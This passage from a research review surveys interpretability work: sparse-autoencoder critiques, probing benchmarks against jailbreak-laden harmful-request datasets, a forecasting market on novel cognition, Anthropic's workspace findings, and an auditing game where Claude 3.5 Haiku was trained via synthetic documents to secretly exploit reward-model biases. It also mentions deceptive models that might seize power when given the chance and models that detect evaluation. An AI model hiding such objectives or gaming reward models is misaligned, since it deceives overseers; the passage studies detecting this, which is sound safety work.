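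He mainly criticised the hope that researchers could look inside a model and see that it was deceiving them, which he called "out of reach". One reason, which he took from Evan Hubinger, is that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when the auditor looks. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still take the chance if it came.

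Segerie also criticized enumerative safety, the proposal to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. He thought this was "doomed from the start" because danger isn't a property of single features. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. The abilities people worry about, such as hacking, come from many parts that are harmless on their own. Circuits are meant to show what the gun feature leads to, which would help, but Segerie thought that checking every circuit would run into the same problem.

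He also thought that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT, the company would far more likely have found it through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, author of the post series the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, wanted interpretability tools to be judged like other engineering tools, by whether they beat the alternatives at a practical job. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024).

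| Predicted content of the paper | Probability | Happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People look at what activates dictionary entries and find it coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Researchers change hand-picked entries and see an effect | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning through the dictionary beats standard light fine-tuning | 20% | No |
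| 5. Running the model through its dictionary removes unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
| 6. Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that the dictionary's training data included | 25% | No |
| 7. They find and fix a new fault that the data did not include | 5% | No |
| 8. The dictionary detects abnormal inputs without examples of them | 15% | No |
| 9. Adversarial training by disturbing dictionary entries | 10% | No |
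| 10. Arbitrary edits to the model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ for each thing it didn't do, where $p$ was the probability he had assigned. The paper gained 0.26 points from its three successes and lost 1.00 from its seven misses, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of things it did, 3, minus the number he had expected, 3.74, so the score grades the paper against his expectations. He forecast well, since the paper did everything he had thought more likely than not and none of the rest.

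The list is weaker evidence about dictionaries than it looks. The three predictions that came true described things researchers had done before, as Casper said at the time. The other seven depended on what Anthropic chose to try, as well as on what the method could do. Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, at one point put the chance at 16% that researchers anywhere would achieve eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet.

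Casper thought it very possible that dictionaries would give researchers useful clues. But he objected that Anthropic promoted the work as safety research without showing that it outperformed other methods, and he had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" better explained the work. Later in 2024 he grew more hopeful, giving a 60% chance that the next big dictionary paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would find and fix a harmful behaviour about as well as fine-tuning could.

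### How complete an explanation has to be

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, debated Nanda and others in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Everyone agreed that the work wasn't useful yet. The sceptics called it "very far from being useful", but still thought it reasonable to spend some of the field's resources on it. They and Nanda disagreed mainly over how much of a model an explanation must cover to help with safety.

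The sceptics argued roughly as follows:

1. Score an explanation by the share of the model's performance it preserves, counting from a crude baseline that predicts each word from word frequencies or from the previous word.
2. On that scale, by a rough calculation, GPT-3.5 already scores about 98% of what GPT-4 does.
3. An explanation that scores 90% might therefore cover only what weaker models can do too, and whatever is dangerous about GPT-4 would be in the missing part.
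4. For large models, an explanation needs to reach about 99%.

This is close to Bushnaq's argument for effective compute. It also applies to the 98.2% loss recovered by OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which is measured against a zeroed layer. If the original loss is 2, the loss from predicting by word frequencies alone is 7 and the loss with a zeroed layer is 13, then 98.2% measured against the zeroed layer is equivalent to 96% measured against word frequencies. That is below the sceptics' threshold for GPT-3.5.

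Nanda doubted that an explanation needed to recover anything like 99% of a model's performance, and said he would be notably less optimistic if he were convinced that it did. He thought GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 mostly because it got a few crucial things right, so an explanation of those things could be valuable whatever its overall score. He also suspected that some performance was lost because substituting an explanation into a running model is a clumsy process. But he conceded that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would need something like 99.9%, and he was fairly pessimistic about that.

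His best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words. Restricting the head to that one job kept 77% of its effect on the loss, while a more specific explanation kept 30% to 40%. The sceptics replied that safety might require "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt and Shlegeris made a narrower claim than Segerie. They doubted the bottom-up approach, which starts from neurons and circuits and works towards an account of the whole model. They were optimistic about other ways of using a model's internals, including some that involve no understanding of them. They also asked for experiments that apply interpretability to a useful task and compare it with other methods.

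### Detecting harmful requests

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind ran such an experiment, reasoning that if dictionaries would ever help with ambitious goals, they should already let people do something new. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well dictionary features detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chatbot from Google.

The training data consisted of 4,046 prompts, a mix of harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a role. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that had not appeared in training. The team hoped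 that a probe built from a few meaningful dictionary entries would handle new tricks better than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up on accidental patterns in its training data.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new disguises.

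A probe using a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse on the new disguises. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. On the new disguises its AUROC was about 0.95, 0.048 lower than with the true activations. The probe on the reconstruction ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the true activations, so the dictionary had evidently lost information about harm.

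The comparison was a bit unfair. The researchers had used the dictionary to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data, which also helped the ordinary probe. And because the baseline scored 0.999, another method had almost no room to do better.

### Why a plain probe can win

When someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a linear probe has a built-in advantage over a probe on dictionary entries. The linear probe scores each activation $x$ as $w \cdot x + c$, and training can choose any direction $w$ that separates the two groups. A probe on dictionary entries also computes a linear function of $x$ while its chosen entries are active, but its direction must be a combination of the few directions that those entries read. Training the autoencoder to rebuild activations fixed those directions earlier, without any information about the task.

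A small mismatch in direction can cost a lot. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by a shift of size $\delta$ along some direction, with random variation of size 1 in every direction. A detector whose own direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the right one sees only part of that shift, and

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 4$, a probe that finds the right direction scores 0.998. A dictionary entry with a cosine of 0.8 to that direction scores 0.988, which means about five times as many wrongly ranked pairs. With a cosine of 0.5, the score falls to 0.92. An entry can therefore have a label that sounds exactly right and still be a poor detector.

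The argument for dictionaries was that a probe with fewer options should make fewer mistakes. Smith and colleagues distinguish patterns that are pure noise, patterns that hold only in the training data's sources, and patterns that indicate harm. With thousands of examples the noise hardly matters, so to help, a sparse probe has to be better at preferring real indicators to accidental ones. But a dictionary has entries for both, and one of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. It's also possible that harmful intent isn't a combination of a few of the model's own concepts, or that the dictionary is missing some of the concepts needed to detect it.

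Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argued in an exchange about the result that it didn't show much about dictionaries in particular, because even a perfect dictionary, with every concept cleanly separated, might not make a better classifier. He thought losing to ordinary methods should instead lower people's estimate of interpretability as a whole. He also said that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability if nobody examines the direction it found.

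Nanda replied that several failures together had changed his mind. He said that if people justify dictionaries on practical grounds, the dictionaries should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a close second place, but the size of the gap suggested that the dictionary hadn't found the right concepts. Marks is right that the test is weak evidence about coverage, since a dictionary could describe a model well and still lose, but the result still counts against dictionaries as detectors.

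### One hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task could easily have been a bad choice for dictionaries, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Each task was to answer a yes-or-no question from a model's activations, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. Nanda supervised this study too.

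The researchers compared probes on 16 or 128 dictionary entries with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. They asked what the dictionary probes would add for someone who already had the standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with the dictionary probes among the candidates and once without them.

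Adding a candidate method can lower test performance when the procedure selects the method with the best validation score. Suppose the best standard method scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while a dictionary probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The procedure picks the dictionary probe, and the test score drops by 0.02. Something like this seems to have happened with plentiful, balanced data, where the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and average performance fell slightly.

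Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, so they tested the probes under harder conditions. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

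In one of those eight cases, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A dictionary entry for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several languages, so entries differ in how general they are, and an entry's label doesn't show how general it is.

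Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes in detecting misuse of biology. It had used each entry's highest value over the whole prompt, whereas the 113-dataset study used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, dictionary probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once they had worked hard enough on the baseline, which was discouraging because they had wanted the dictionaries to win.

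They also compared eight types of sparse autoencoder released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones reconstruct activations better with the same number of active entries, but the probes built on them were better by a margin small enough to be chance. This is evidence against the 2023 view that the remaining problems were engineering, since better engineering didn't make the autoencoders clearly more useful.

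One commenter objected that the study used the same layer for every dataset and chose it because the standard methods did best there. A respondent agreed that this somewhat favoured those methods but doubted that it made a big difference. The study's other main limit, which its researchers acknowledge, is that it uses probing as a proxy for usefulness in general.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

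In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with simpler methods at detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. The team, mostly from Stanford, sampled 500 concepts from the Gemma Scope dictionaries' descriptions for each of four layers, two in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and two in a 9-billion-parameter one. It included Atticus Geiger, who has argued that anyone able to define a concept can train a better detector for it.

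A language model wrote the training data, which had 144 examples per concept. Each example cost under $0.00006, so the examples for each concept cost less than a cent. People often defend dictionaries by pointing out that they need no labels, but this argument is weaker when labels are so cheap.

For steering, a language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

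$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's request scores zero.

Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the best methods included difference-in-means, which subtracts average activations and is also used to steer models. Dictionaries weren't competitive at steering or detection. Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, was competitive at both.

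Dictionaries have since done somewhat better at steering. In a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that part of the problem was how people labelled and chose the entries. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for entries whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best matches that also had a strong effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each.

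Entries chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Prompting still worked better, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this baseline can seem unfair, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions. Their result helps explain why automatically labelled entries did so badly. But they kept only the best matches, while *AxBench* sampled its concepts. Finding those matches also required labelled data, which could have been used with one of the simpler methods instead.

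### Looking for something nobody has labelled

Supporters of dictionaries answer most of these criticisms well by arguing that researchers tested them on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) accepts the negative results on probing and steering but recommends dictionaries for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. It proposes uses in auditing, fairness, and the social and health sciences.

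Some of the evidence for this view comes from the negative studies. The DeepMind team wasn't sure it would ever have noticed the question-mark problem with ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One entry separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

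They also found an entry that seemed to detect ungrammatical English. It often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or not. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their votes contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had contradicted 13%. On the mislabelled sentences, the entry agreed with the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. That makes sense, because the probe had learned from the faulty labels and the dictionary had learned without labels.

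But stronger baselines made these successes less impressive too. An ordinary probe trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran the ordinary detector of ChatGPT writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most to punctuation, which would have exposed the flaw. Kantamneni and Engels still found the dictionary much easier to use, because tools for browsing its entries already exist. They also thought their baseline would miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important.

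Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where people know what they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They reduced this bias by switching off internal features related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder cases, though he still believes few other methods could even attempt them.

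Discovery is also hard to score, because nobody has a list of everything there was to find. Planting a known fault avoids this problem, and *AuditBench* is probably the closest thing to a controlled test. Sparse autoencoders added little there. The case for discovery therefore currently depends on convenience and a few good examples. A discovery that no other method could have made would strengthen it considerably.

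### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

After the probing result, the DeepMind team gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues said that the result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge of bioweapons and detecting deception. The successes tended to be narrow, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The team thought that a real breakthrough would have produced convincing uses more easily. They wrote that sparse autoencoders and related tools such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and "plausibly never will". They didn't give up on the tool, and Google DeepMind released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

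When Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda no longer expected to fully reverse-engineer models. He now hoped that identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would help when combined with other safety methods.

The team announced the broader change in December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues wrote that over the past year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. They would choose problems that suited their skills and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give feedback now. They invited other researchers to do the same. They still saw a place for exploratory work, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether any insight was real.

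They also adopted what they called method minimalism. A researcher should start with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and should design something more complicated only after these have failed. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being evaluated, in which simple steering had done more than complex methods.

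The change attracted criticism from people who care more about understanding. One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that the most important breakthroughs can rarely be justified in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, objects that interpretability research takes on the extra work of looking inside a model and then competes with black-box methods that skip it. The research that survives is whatever beats those methods, which may not be the research that produces understanding.

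These are fair warnings about choosing research by its short-term payoff. But the change came from a complaint that nobody could tell whether dictionaries were getting better at anything that mattered, and the critics would still need another way to tell.

### Which of the sceptics were right

Dictionaries failed, but other methods that look inside a model won the main comparisons.

| Test | What did best | Does it use the model's internals? |
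| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | Linear probe | Yes |
| 113 classification datasets (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Standard classifiers on raw activations | Yes |
| Detecting 500 concepts per layer (Wu and colleagues) | Difference-in-means and similar methods | Yes |
| Steering towards those concepts (Wu and colleagues) | Prompting | No |
| Finding planted faults (*AuditBench*) | A tool that gives the model varied texts to complete | No |

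Methods that use a model's internals did best at recognising a known property. However, the studies in the top two rows compared only methods that read activations, and a separate language model reading the same prompts might have done as well. Black-box methods did best at changing behaviour and finding hidden faults.

Of the sceptics, Greenblatt and Shlegeris have been the most accurate so far. They doubted bottom-up interpretability but expected other uses of a model's internals to be promising, and both views have held up. No one has yet tested their 99% figure by checking whether explanations below that level miss the dangerous parts of a model.

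Casper, a leading critic, was right in his ten predictions for Anthropic's paper, but his later optimism proved excessive. The DeepMind team's next major report on dictionaries, in March 2025, found that they performed worse than a linear probe, and the work did not fix any harmful behaviour.

Segerie's rule that it's probably better to do things without interpretability has mostly held for dictionaries when people knew what they were looking for, apart from a few narrow successes such as the one with regular expressions. Whether it has held for interpretability in general depends on what counts as interpretability. Marks wouldn't count a probe used as a classifier, and Segerie wasn't sure that steering counts. His claim that auditing for deception was "out of reach" was too strong, as he later admitted. Auditors with white-box tools find some planted faults, but he was right that questioning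 the model would often work better.

If using probes counts as looking inside a model, the prediction that doing so would never have any practical use is wrong. In the DeepMind study, a linear probe detected harmful requests in disguises that were not in its training data. Running the probe takes little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, and expected that developers could already use such probes as low-compute monitors on frontier models.

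## Yudkowsky's forecast that no new kind of cognition would be found by the end of 2026

The sceptics of dictionaries doubted that the structure people found inside large models would be of much practical use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expected all of that structure to be of kinds that AI or cognitive science already understood in 2006.

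Yudkowsky turned the forecast into a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions and the price serves as a probability. He opened it after a 2022 study located and edited a fact inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

### What would count as new

The market's title begins *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. It resolves Yes if someone has found, inside a large language model, a pattern or representation whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky, who is the only judge, chose 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning.

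Yudkowsky ruled out several kinds of finding in advance. Spatial coordinates don't count, because video games used them long before 2006. Linear regression, k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar stored examples) and learning algorithms that neuroscientists already knew don't count either. He never defined "useful", but he wrote about patterns that support a model's abilities, so he probably meant useful to the model, not to engineers.

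Yudkowsky also said he meant that by the end of 2026, people would not "grasp any inkling" of the cognition that lets language models do much more than the AI of 2006. In January 2025 he gave an example of such an ability: "Being able to talk like a person."

He began with the GPT-J study, which changed the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. "Good old-fashioned AI" programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, could already store such a fact as something like in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). GPT-J could do more with it, such as giving directions to the tower from Berlin, but the study did not explain how. Yudkowsky expected researchers to keep finding the steps that old-fashioned programs could also perform and to keep missing whatever made the impressive answers possible.

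*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay whose title plays on Yudkowsky's phrase for neural networks, counts the Eiffel Tower edit among the "clear interpretability successes". It argues that matrix operations are by far the easiest to understand of the ways to build general intelligence, and that networks are hard to understand because of the subject matter they learn. The edit could be a success and still be consistent with Yudkowsky's forecast, since what it found was familiar.

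### The price

| Date | Price of Yes | Traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 December 2024 | 38% | 767 |
| 17 January 2025 | 34% | 776 |
| 31 January 2025 | 30% | 781 |
| Between February and November 2025 | 26% | 789 |
| 24 November 2025 | 20% | 799 |
| 14 December 2025 | 11% | 802 |

The passage of time can explain much of the fall. If the chance of a discovery were spread evenly over the time left, a price of 38% in mid-December 2024 would have drifted to about 23% by 24 November 2025 without any news, close to the actual 20%. The price dropped to 11% over the next three weeks, much faster than time alone would explain. Only three new traders joined in those weeks, but total trading grew from 430,000 to 470,000 units of play money, so a few large bets may have caused the drop.

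The 11% predates the most widely discussed candidate, Anthropic's workspace paper, by nearly seven months.

### Addition by rotation

The small network that learned modular addition by handling numbers as waves is one of the cleanest cases in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113, so its totals wrapped round after 112. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles using the trigonometric identities taught at school, and scores every possible answer $c$ roughly as

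$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over a handful of frequencies. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. Using several frequencies helps because near misses are hard to separate with only one. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 at $k = 1$ but −0.61 at $k = 40$.

The network had learned only these sums, so it wasn't a language model and the result doesn't meet Yudkowsky's terms. The result would probably also fail on novelty because the mathematics is centuries old, though nobody in 2006 would have been likely to write an adder this way.

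Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something similar inside real language models, including GPT-J, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The models store a number $a$ partly as its size and partly as its position on several circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A number's size combined with its position on a circle traces out a helix. To add 36 and 59, a model can rotate one number's helix by the other's. On the circle of period 10, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their sum, 540 degrees, is the same angle as 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 corresponds to 95. Activations computed from the helix formula worked much like real ones when put into the models.

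This finding meets the market's first two conditions, because the pattern is inside a language model and the model uses it. Its novelty is doubtful, because in 1982 the psychologist Roger Shepard had already represented musical pitch as a helix, with height for how high a note is and a circle for its place in the octave. A trader could argue that nobody had proposed adding numbers this way, but computers were already good at adding numbers before 2006, and Yudkowsky asked about abilities they lacked.

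### Algorithms learned from examples in the prompt

The best claim to a new algorithm comes from another kind of small network. Give a transformer a list of example inputs and outputs, then a new input, and it can often work out the rule and apply it without any change to its weights. Suppose the examples are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a straight line through zero with slope $w$. Starting from a slope of 0, one step of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a guess by following the error downhill, gives

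$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. An attention layer can compute this sum, because it adds up contributions from earlier tokens in proportion to how well each matches the current one. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4.2) and a step size of 0.2, the sum gives a slope of 2.08, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6.24.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by varying the amount of noise in the examples. The networks learned a method that the researchers called novel. It combines momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, with rescaling according to the noise, and it matched or beat many reasonable alternatives. A trader in the market quoted the researchers' summary while buying Yes.

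The networks were simplified transformers trained on artificial regression problems, so the finding doesn't come from a language model. It also isn't obvious that a new combination of gradient descent, momentum and rescaling would count, since all three are old. If a frontier model were found to use this method when it learns from examples in a prompt, the result would at least challenge the criterion, because the language systems of 2006 couldn't learn new tasks from a few examples of text.

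### A workspace inside Claude

The strongest candidate appeared in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A team at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call this part of the model's activity the J-space.

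Anthropic researchers were looking for concepts that Claude could put into words, and found that Claude also reasons with them. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" is active in the J-space before Claude answers 8, though the word never appears in the prompt or the reply. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency, so the computations behind all four use the same representation.

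Another experiment swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, a blog post about the paper, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning.

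With the J-space's most active contents deleted throughout a text, Claude could still speak fluently, classify sentiment and pull facts from passages. But its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, and its summaries and rhymes became worse than those of a much smaller model. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model.

The account also led Gurnee and colleagues to train a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the model uses the same representations to report its thoughts and to reason silently.

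So the finding is inside a frontier developer's language model, and it is useful to the model. The researchers designed the study around an existing theory, which makes it easier to judge whether the finding was unknown in 2006. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace the idea to a 1988 book by Bernard Baars. In that theory, the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. In 1998, Dehaene and his colleagues proposed a version made of neurons. AI had a similar design in Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech recogniser whose separate modules posted their guesses on a common "blackboard".

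The best argument for Yes is that Claude's workspace differs from the brain's. The brain's is supposed to depend on specialised cells with long connections and on activity that loops back. Claude's consists of overlapping directions in ordinary units, and the broadcast happens in one pass through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark and want to know whether the brain uses a similar code. We might learn something new from these differences about how a workspace can be built. They are weaker evidence for a new kind of meaning, because researchers have studied representations spread over many shared units since at least the 1980s.

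Some critics reject the comparison with the theory. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the paper drops most of the requirements for a workspace that don't naturally come with being able to report something. If he is right, the argument that neuroscience had this in 1988 is a weaker reason to vote No. But the remaining finding, that a model reasons with concepts it can name, is hardly a new kind of cognition.

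Fluency is a bigger problem for the Yes side. Yudkowsky's one example of an unexplained ability was talking like a person, and Claude can still hold an ordinary conversation after losing its J-space. Most of what produces that ability is in activity the paper does not explain.

| Candidate | In a language model? | Useful to the model? | Unknown in 2006? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition by trigonometry | No | Yes | Probably not |
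| Numbers on a helix | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Optimisation learned in context | No, a simplified transformer | Yes | Arguably |
| Workspace | Yes | Yes | No, apart from its implementation |

Traders also suggested work on how language models track which attribute belongs to which person in a text. Someone replied that old-fashioned AI did this with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris). The same objection applies to the rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because AI programs made plans long before 2006.

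### Whether anything could count

One trader asked what would happen if everything in a language model turned out to consist of a dozen known things. Then only their organisation could be new, and the systems organising them might be made from the same dozen. Another trader, apparently Victor Levoso, who described himself as the top bettor on Yes, made the objection more directly in the market's comments. He wrote that if people understood language models completely and the answer was still No, the idea of cognition unknown in 2006 was "probably just not coherent".

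In the same thread, Levoso suggested the ability to explain jokes as a test case, since older AI couldn't easily do it and researchers could break it into parts. He said he expected that kind of result in an Anthropic paper by 2026. In January 2025 he asked Yudkowsky for the simplest ability that would count. Yudkowsky answered "Talk like a person", and Levoso asked for something narrower.

Other replies, probably by Yudkowsky, narrowed the terms by requiring the discovery to teach people something about semantic representations in general. A more compact way of representing an intervention in a causal model, learned from studying a language model, would "definitely" count. Extracting better causal models in a known format would not, because nobody would have understood a new algorithm.

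These answers make the criterion more coherent than Levoso allowed, but the judge still has discretion. Traders have to estimate both the chance that someone makes a serious discovery and the chance that Yudkowsky accepts it. For instance, if traders in December 2025 thought a serious candidate had a 50% chance of appearing, a price of 11% would imply a 22% chance that he would accept it. In a comment that is evidently his, he announced that he had sold all his shares, 564 units of No, to avoid "any appearance of conflict of interest". He still has an interest in having been right.

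The tools also make a No outcome more likely. The Jacobian lens labels directions with single words from the model's vocabulary, and automatic descriptions of neurons are written in English. There would probably be no word for a pattern with an unfamiliar meaning, so these methods would miss it or give it the nearest familiar label. An improved lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, finds intermediate steps more reliably but still labels them with words. Not finding new cognition is therefore fairly weak evidence that language models have none.

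### Less than four weeks before the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, the forecast is unresolved but likely to come true on the market's terms. No candidate clearly meets all three conditions, and the closest one's design is based on a theory from 1988.

The sentence about "any inkling" has held up less well. Researchers know that Claude's multi-step reasoning depends on a small set of shared representations. They can read some of the steps and change the answer by changing them. That is at least an inkling of how a model does things that no AI could do in 2006. Yudkowsky could reply that each step they can read, such as recalling how many legs a spider has, is old-fashioned, as he predicted. The reply has some merit, but it concerns the parts of an ability, while the original sentence was about understanding the ability itself.

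Neither version measures how much interpretability can do for safety. Finding that a frontier model was planning to deceive a user would be among the most important results the field could produce, even though deception is a familiar kind of thought that auditors can recognise without a new theory of cognition.

Yudkowsky's wider pessimism is about how completely researchers understand neural networks. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, compares neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue's builders knew exactly what each number in the program meant. The page puts progress on interpretability at "not even one-thousandth" of that understanding, though it says nobody calculated the figure. The market can't settle that claim, because finding one new algorithm would resolve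 it Yes even if nearly every weight in the model remained unexplained.

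## Interpretability in the safety audits of production models

Developers test frontier models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, and Anthropic now also examines its models' activations. The prediction that interpretability would never scale matters most in these audits, because a developer can still retrain the model in response to what it learns. Interpretability should be compared with black-box testing, since a fault that anyone could find by talking to the model is little reason to look inside it.

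### A planted objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published the results of an auditing game, in which one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and other groups look for it without knowing what it is. Sam Marks and his colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. A reward model is a separate network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and it can have biases that the chatbot learns to exploit.

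Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training:

1. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
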